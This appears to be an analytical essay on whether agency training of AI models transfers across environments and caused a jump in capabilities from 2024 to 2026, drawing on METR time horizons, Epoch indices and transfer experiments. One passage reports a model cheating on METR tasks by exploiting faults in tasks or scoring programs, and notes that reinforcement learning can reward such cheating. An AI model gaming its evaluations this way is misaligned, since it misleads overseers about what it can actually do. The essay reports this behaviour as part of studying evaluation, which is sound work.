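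Liu, Yu and colleagues think that general habits carried over as well. A poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can work through the cases: folding loses one chip, and calling loses two. The researchers had GPT-4.1 search for such reasoning in 290 games and nearly 47,000 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. But pretraining text is full of case-by-case proofs, so finding the habit in both places does not show that it transferred from the games to the mathematics. Better evidence is that training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning, even though the rules and format were the same.

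### Training in one environment, testing in the rest

In this research, an environment is a simulated world with its own rules, tools and tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of transfer between environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory). They first trained the model by imitation so that it had some chance of success in each environment. Then they trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in one environment, and repeated every run three times. The table gives success rates in percent, with the gain in the training environment in the second column.

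| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

Performance fell in all twelve tests outside the training environment. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in a room described in text, yet training that made the model very good at ALFWorld's household chores nearly halved its success rate on SciWorld's laboratory tasks.

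Performance on other tasks fell less when the training environment gave the agent more to read at each step, measured in characters. It also fell less when the training tasks were harder to plan, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with failed attempts counted as 50. SciWorld and Sokoban scored fairly high on both measures. WebShop had long descriptions but needed little planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions were about half as long as those of the others. Realism made no visible difference, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, reduced performance elsewhere less than training on ALFWorld, which simulates housework.

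The differences in loss may reflect how much each run learned as well as which environment it trained on, and four environments are too few to settle this. The average loss elsewhere was about a tenth of a point for every point gained in ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, and about a sixth of a point for every point gained in WebShop. To check whether the amount learned explained the differences, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long. The gain grew to 68 points and the average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. The environment probably matters, but less than a ranking by losses alone implies.

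The researchers also changed one of the features directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a mention of a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page, to what the agent saw in half of the training attempts. In a version of the model without the full warm-up, Sokoban training had cut WebShop success from 34% to 15%, but with the distractions it fell only to 25%. WebShop training had lowered success at household chores, but with distractions it raised success from 22% to 26%. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn to pick out what matters from a cluttered description in one environment and apply that skill in another.

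Simply practising in an environment seems to protect performance there during later training elsewhere. Sokoban training lowered WebShop success by only about 4 points after the warm-up, from 38% to 34%, compared with 19 points without it. The warm-up examples for WebShop were the model's own attempts, failures included, so they can't have taught it much about shopping well. The warm-up did not include Sokoban, and the warmed-up model lost more of its Sokoban ability when it trained on other tasks than the model without the warm-up did.

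Writing out reasoning during training also helped skills carry over. Without the full warm-up, a model that learned household chores by acting directly did slightly better at them than one that reasoned first (77% against 73%). But it succeeded only 0.8% of the time in WebShop, compared with 15% for the model that reasoned. It had evidently learned shortcuts that didn't help outside the household tasks. The effect was uneven, and some models trained without reasoning did better at Sokoban than those trained with it.

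Training in one environment doesn't always reduce performance in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also trained agents in a single environment, using Qwen2.5 models, and found that they improved in most of the environments left out of training. The agents still did much better where they had trained, and the amount of transfer depended heavily on the new environment. Training on either shopping or answering questions with a search engine improved performance on the other, probably because both consist largely of searching. That improvement could come from familiarity with a tool as easily as from a habit of planning.

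At the other extreme, some skills did not transfer at all. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes seven small models, one trained on each combination of three kinds of video game: combat, obstacle courses and dodging. Each model then played one new game of each kind. Models without combat training scored zero in the new combat game, a shooter. In the other two games, models without the matching training did about as well as random play. Adding obstacle courses to the training made models worse at dodging, because they kept running forward and fell off the small platform. The experiment is weak evidence about office work, since it had only ten attempts per game and tested skills that depend on reflexes, but it shows how a habit learned on one task can carry over to another and do harm.

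### From office work to software

The best evidence that useful habits carry over comes from larger, more realistic tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training a model on long office tasks, none involving software engineering, improved its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), from the same research group, puts the improvement at 20.5% to 26.3%.

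New coding knowledge is unlikely to explain the improvement at coding, because the office tasks contained no code and no conventions for organising a program. The researchers compared the model's attempts before and after training and found that, in both kinds of work, the trained model was better at deciding what to do next, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the original requirements and checking whether an action had worked. They call the link between these habits and the office training a hypothesis. Practice with tools over many turns could also have contributed, since both kinds of work require such tool use.

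The same group found that training a model to obey constraints in a single reply raised its score for remembering instructions in long conversations by 22 points. The shopping agent described earlier failed because it forgot an instruction, so remembering instructions could matter for long tasks in many fields.

Within software, transfer has been good in some experiments and poor in others. One pass of training on 1,700 coding tasks raised a model's scores on all six outside coding tests, with three different scaffolds. The tasks in one test lasted several hours, far longer than any in the training. Better programming knowledge or better habits could explain gains under three scaffolds, but familiarity with one scaffold can't. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) had a model imitate about 10,300 recorded attempts at software tasks. The model's average score on command-line tasks rose from 47% to 50%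 with two scaffolds, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that agents trained to fix reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building a software library, even though these tasks require the same programming languages and much of the same knowledge as bug fixing. The researchers recommend training tasks that make the agent explore a codebase, require nontrivial reasoning and match the output format of the intended work. If a format mismatch can block transfer between two kinds of programming, some of an agent's apparent lack of skill in a new field may come from too little practice with its format, which a developer can easily fix.

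### Would thousands of environments be enough?

Most of these experiments used only one or a few environments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that this is why transfer is poor. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on such a wide range of text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues predict that models will similarly adapt quickly to entirely new tasks once reinforcement learning covers thousands of varied environments. If so, f in the formula above would rise as training became more varied.

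The essay estimates how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. If reinforcement learning used as much computation as the largest companies then used for pretraining, it would cover about a thousand times more, or some 6,000 years of tasks, which the essay rounds to the order of 10,000.

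Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose having models copy existing software. The model gets a detailed specification and has to produce a program that behaves exactly like the original. A computer can check the result, and long copying jobs should reward the habits that long tasks need, such as noticing earlier mistakes and recovering from them. Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the prediction, since Mechanize, the startup that published the essay, develops training environments. But they doubt that copying software would make models competent at management or at planning outside software.

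The opposing view is that this limit applies to reinforcement learning in general. Pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, and reinforcement learning deepens only the skills that developers choose and can score automatically. Training in thousands of environments would then produce thousands of isolated skills, without improving the model at work that is hard to check. Ruthenis made a prediction of this kind in *A Bear Case*.

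Later experiments support one of the essay's claims, that variety matters more than volume. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on growing collections of automatically checked environments and tested them on 50 other environments. Results improved each time the collection grew. Volume alone can't have been the cause, since a single environment could already generate unlimited problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems in four kinds of coding environment improved more at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real competition problems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) offers a reason. An agent never has to work out a new set of rules if it stays in one world, however many tasks it gets there, so training does not reward it for doing so.

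The largest of these experiments, *Agent-World* (2026), came close to the numbers in the essay. It increased the number of training environments from none to 1,978 and measured performance on four tests of tool use. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, climbing fastest between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. Much of the gain came from one test, web search, which rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a similar slowdown with far fewer environments. Its models, trained on 85 carefully verified environments and 2,575 tasks, did better than rivals trained on many more, so quality can partly replace quantity.

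These curves show broad improvement but no sudden onset of the ability to learn any new task. They may also exaggerate how much planning skill carried over. All the tests in the two studies require an agent to call software tools correctly, and a model that has seen hundreds of tool descriptions will interpret the next one more easily. *EnvFactory* itself credits the variety of tool descriptions, situations and sequences of steps. The model's starting ability also matters. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports gains of 4 to 12 points on three tests of tool use after imitation in artificial environments, but finds that the strategies small models then learned by reinforcement learning carried over poorly. Larger models might therefore gain more from the same environments, and the studies of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters may underestimate transfer in commercial systems.

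None of these experiments tests whether planning skill carries over to work that a program can't check, which is where the opposing view is strongest. Training on office work led to gains in software, but a program can check software. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train a model on work that a program can check, then have experts judge it on work that no program can check, such as choosing a research direction. For now, wide transfer among checkable tasks is well supported, but transfer beyond them is mostly a guess.

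The size of a jump depends a lot on how quickly a developer can add variety to the training environments. Going from ten environments to five hundred between two successive models could produce a large gain in many kinds of tool use at once, while going from five hundred to two thousand would add less. Building environments by hand takes time, so the gain would normally be spread over several models. Copying existing software would remove much of that delay, because each finished program supplies both a task and a way to check it, but all the resulting environments would be software.

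## Has agency training produced a jump in the record of 2024 to 2026?

If agency training gives a model habits that help with many kinds of task, the gain should appear in the scores of released models. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and OpenAI released o3 in April. A jump caused by this training should appear in those months, or somewhat later if developers needed several attempts to make the training work.

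### Faster growth since 2024

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows how long the best models' 50% horizon took to double.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
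| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The rows cover overlapping periods, so the growth rate in the first one includes the fast recent years and overstates growth in the early ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and the recent pace at about tenfold. Doubling every 109 days gives roughly tenfold growth in a year, and doubling every 89 days gives about 17-fold.

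The exact pace of growth in time horizons depends on the tasks used to measure them. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But horizons measured on the old tasks have also grown faster since 2024, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the new ones.

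The human times are a weaker point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. METR's public data also can't rule out that the most skilled testers attempted the hardest tasks. If they did, their times would be too short for an ordinary professional, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

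*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all computing power. This fits Ord's argument that the first reasoning models improved quickly because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. No slowdown is clearly visible yet. According to Newsroom America, METR found in its November 2026 update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

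### A step or a steeper slope?

A faster trend could begin with a sudden jump in one or two models, or build up a little with each release. To tell which happened, we can extend the earlier trend and calculate how many months ahead of it each model was.

The next table starts from GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. It uses two versions of the earlier trend, METR's doubling every 196 days and a slower tripling every year. For example, o3 came out 25 months after GPT-4 with a horizon of 121 minutes, about 35 times as long. If the horizon tripled every year, that increase would take 39 months, so o3 came 14 months ahead of the slower trend.

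| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Lead over 196-day doubling | Lead over threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | −11 months | −10 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 3 months | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 8 months | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 9 months | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 10 months | 17 months |

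o3 and its successors meet the working standard of a year's lead when measured against the slower trend, but none of them does against the faster one. The slower trend is the fairer baseline because it leaves out the later models. Most of the change came between May 2024 and April 2025, when the best models went from well behind the slower trend to well ahead of it. Developers introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning during that period, but o1-preview and o1 also came out in those months, so users got the gain in several steps. Over the next seven months, the lead grew by only two or three months.

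The time horizon rose again in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. That puts the model at least 15 months ahead of the faster trend and about two years ahead of the slower one. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the size of this second rise is unknown.

These leads are rough estimates. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which puts its lead over the slower trend at 9 to 25 months. The leads also depend on the starting point, GPT-4. If GPT-4's true horizon was 6.9 minutes, the top of its interval, every lead over the slower trend shrinks by about seven months.

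The rise after GPT-4o is unlikely to be even partly an artifact of measuring ability in human time, although tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2. Fithian's analysis also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those estimates followed METR's published curve almost exactly. METR's method apparently tracks ability even where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

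Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the same question on four measures: METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the older models, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the data fit both a step and a steeper slope.

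Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the step may result from fitting two straight lines to a smooth curve. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared models for such conditions. The comparison is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

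### Steady growth on the wider index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has grown fairly steadily since the reasoning models arrived, by 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch. OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At the rate Epoch reports, OpenAI's yearly gain would take 14 months, only two months longer.

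The index and the time horizon agree reasonably well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace METR has measured. A straight line on the index therefore already implies very fast growth in task length, and a jump would have to appear as a rise above that line.

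The largest reported departure from trend is at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and studied its public and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at that rate puts the company 11 months ahead of its old trend, with a range of 6 to 22 months. That gain is close to the working standard for a jump, but it accumulated over a year and several models.

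Some of the progress in this period may have come in a single jump, at Claude Mythos. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data well. In dprkay's plots, Mythos replaces Opus as Anthropic's largest model family. If Mythos is larger, the jump could just as easily come from more pretraining as from better agency training.

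METR's caveats, as Infobae reports them, also apply to the slope. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The index also relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could overstate the real improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this time, and a company that copies known methods can improve faster than the field without the field speeding up.

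Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

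### Jumps that depend on the scoring or the scaffold

The most dramatic rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the test came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the scaffold that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models from different companies. That same day, it scored 99.9% with a second scaffold, which manages the model's memory using features designed by OpenAI.

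The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is large, but it can't be converted into years of earlier progress, because the test was too new to have an earlier trend. It may also exaggerate the gain in ability, since a player that must discover several rules of a game in sequence may score almost nothing until it can discover all of them.

The second scaffold added another 37 points without any further training, so the difference between March's 0.5% and September's 99.9% reflects both the new model and the new scaffold. The 37 points can't be credited to the scaffold alone, since OpenAI may have trained Astra to use those memory features, and another model might gain much less from them.

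A scoring decision can create an equally large gap. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and in some runs the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the task or its scoring program instead of doing the work. METR estimates the model's time horizon at 11 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The ratio is about 25, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the scoring rule alone makes a difference equal to 18 months of progress, more than the year that would qualify as a jump.

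METR looks for cheating with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious runs. These checks have become more important because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the test, so training that makes a model better at finishing long tasks can also make it better at cheating on them. Without careful checks, improved cheating would look like improved ability to finish long tasks.

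*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, the collection of software repairs, came from inadequate tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. It also notes that developers now often use the same kind of step-by-step scores to train agents and to evaluate them. If both sets of scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, training will raise the test result without making the agent more useful.

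### Comparisons with the pretraining held fixed

Trends across released models reflect many changes besides agency training. A better test would measure one pretrained model before and after agency training, with the same scaffold and the same amount of computation per task. Developers of the largest models usually publish scores only for the finished product, so the available comparisons are less well controlled.

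| Comparison | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on METR's agentic tasks (Aschenbrenner's figures) | 5% | nearly 40% | Fine-tuning, tools and scaffold |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, longest reliable list of additions | under 4 words | over 100 words | Fine-tuning and written reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 8B on household chores in ALFWorld | 22% | 83% | Reinforcement learning on those chores |
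| GPT-4 and GPT-5, 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | Fine-tuning, thinking time, tools and possibly pretraining |

Only the third row comes close to isolating agency training, and the model in that row got worse at other kinds of tasks. The last row covers the most realistic work. It depends on OpenAI's figures for how well its pretrained models predict text, which barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

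If this is right, fine-tuning and the longer reasoning it made possible raised the horizon about 61-fold, or nearly six doublings, with little help from pretraining. That would be strong evidence for an agency overhang, because a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-4 could be trained to do far longer tasks. But the gain was spread over 29 months and several OpenAI models. That was still faster than the old trend of threefold growth a year, which would have taken 45 months to produce the same gain.

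OpenAI's figures on text prediction may be too weak to support this conclusion. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Two pretrained models that predict text equally well can also differ in ways that matter for agents. If the newer one is cheaper to run, for instance, its developer can afford many more attempts during reinforcement learning.

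Two of Anthropic's unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that the models in each pair share their pretraining. They differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, about three weeks of progress at the company's recent pace. This suggests that the last rounds of fine-tuning add only a little to a pretrained model. Both models in each pair had probably already been through most of their agency training, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of the first rounds.

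### Reliability at work

A model could also jump on benchmarks without getting much better at the work people give it. OpenAI has published the best long-run data on this, from tasks its researchers assign to agents. Naam read the first series, which covered January to July 2026, as flat. The November update, with a longer series and a revised method, shows a clear rise. OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

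METR's curve converts these percentages into approximate horizons. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the length at which an agent succeeds half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is fast but does not depart from the benchmark trend. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time rose from about 13 minutes to 16.

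This may explain why Naam and OpenAI describe the data so differently. Naam looks mainly at the 80% horizon, which he puts at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, and finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. OpenAI emphasises the success rate on long tasks, which at least doubled. Agents can become much more likely to finish a four-hour task while still failing short ones nearly as often as before. The calculation is rough because it fits each curve to two points and then extrapolates well below two hours.

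The success rate may also understate progress. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hold the rate down.

Naam reports that Google's agents had an 80% horizon of only about nine minutes on the company's own work. Benchmark estimates are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled professionals who are new to the problem, while a researcher who already knows the program may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applies, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times as high as the horizons on real tasks.

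Unclear goals account for some of the rest. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's November exercises.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so OpenAI's researchers often have to supervise agents closely. Success also varies by type of work, from 69% for communication tasks to 43% for building research infrastructure. An employer who doesn't know which assignments will fail has to check all of them, which limits the time saved by even a large rise in the average success rate.

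Rerunning an agent on a task it failed often doesn't help. In 83% of model-task pairs in METR's data, the model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, according to Fithian. If attempts were independent and had the success rates that METR's method assigns to tasks of that length, the figure would be only about 60%. Many failures therefore happen because the model can't do something the task requires, rather than through bad luck. Better general habits would prevent some of these failures, but preventing others probably requires specific knowledge or practice.

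In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are consistent with this, because an agent that sometimes completes a task that takes several days can still fail most tasks that take an afternoon. But they rule out a sudden jump to agents that companies can leave to do such projects unsupervised.

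### Why the cause is hard to identify

Agency training was one of several things that changed in the months when progress sped up. Epoch AI lists more computation during use, heavier reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning, which all arrived at about the same time. These changes also depend on one another. A model can't make good use of long reasoning until training has taught it to notice dead ends, and that training does little good if the model can't reason at length.

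When two changes depend on each other like this, there may be no single correct way to divide the improvement between them. Suppose a model completes 5% of long tasks, either extra training or extra thinking time alone raises that to 8%, and both together raise it to 40%. The training adds 3 percentage points if it comes first and 32 if it comes second. Both figures are correct, and comparing an old model with a new one that has both changes shows only the total gain of 35 points.

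Chen and colleagues report that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, and they consider how to divide the credit between model and scaffold one of the field's main open questions. The size of the effect varies. When METR ran its new tasks in two general-purpose scaffolds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in one and 57 in the other, and o3's was 116 and 119. Switching between scaffolds like these can't explain the growth in horizons since 2024. The scaffold mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI had designed the memory features for its own models.

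The pattern of gains across tasks is better evidence that reinforcement learning caused them than their timing is. Progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. It did not visibly accelerate on the WeirdML benchmark, and it has been slower in work that calls for judgement. More pretraining would probably produce more even gains. However, developers also choose pretraining text with mathematics and programming in mind, so pretraining could also have contributed to this pattern.

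Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agency training should strengthen all of these, but a stronger pretrained model could also adapt better to mistakes because it would detect more of them.

OpenAI's pretrained models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, as thezvi notes, so pretraining is a serious alternative explanation for the gains in 2026. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 can't be credited to agency training alone, because the rise on that benchmark came in the same period.

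AI systems have also begun to speed up their own development. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, although Infobae stresses that this share is uncertain. According to Naam, however, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

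If METR is right, the indirect effect of agency training may have been larger than anything visible in one model's scores. The training made agents useful enough to write code and run experiments, and those agents then helped improve pretraining, scaffolds and later agency training. thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Such a feedback loop would appear in the record as a steepening trend that no single training run caused.

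Developers could separate these causes with data they probably already have. They could save copies of a model throughout its agency training, test them all on the same long tasks with one scaffold and a fixed compute limit, and then do the same with an older pretrained model. If performance rose steeply for the new model but only gradually for the old one, that would point to a threshold in pretraining, while a steep rise in both would show that agency training itself had been missing.
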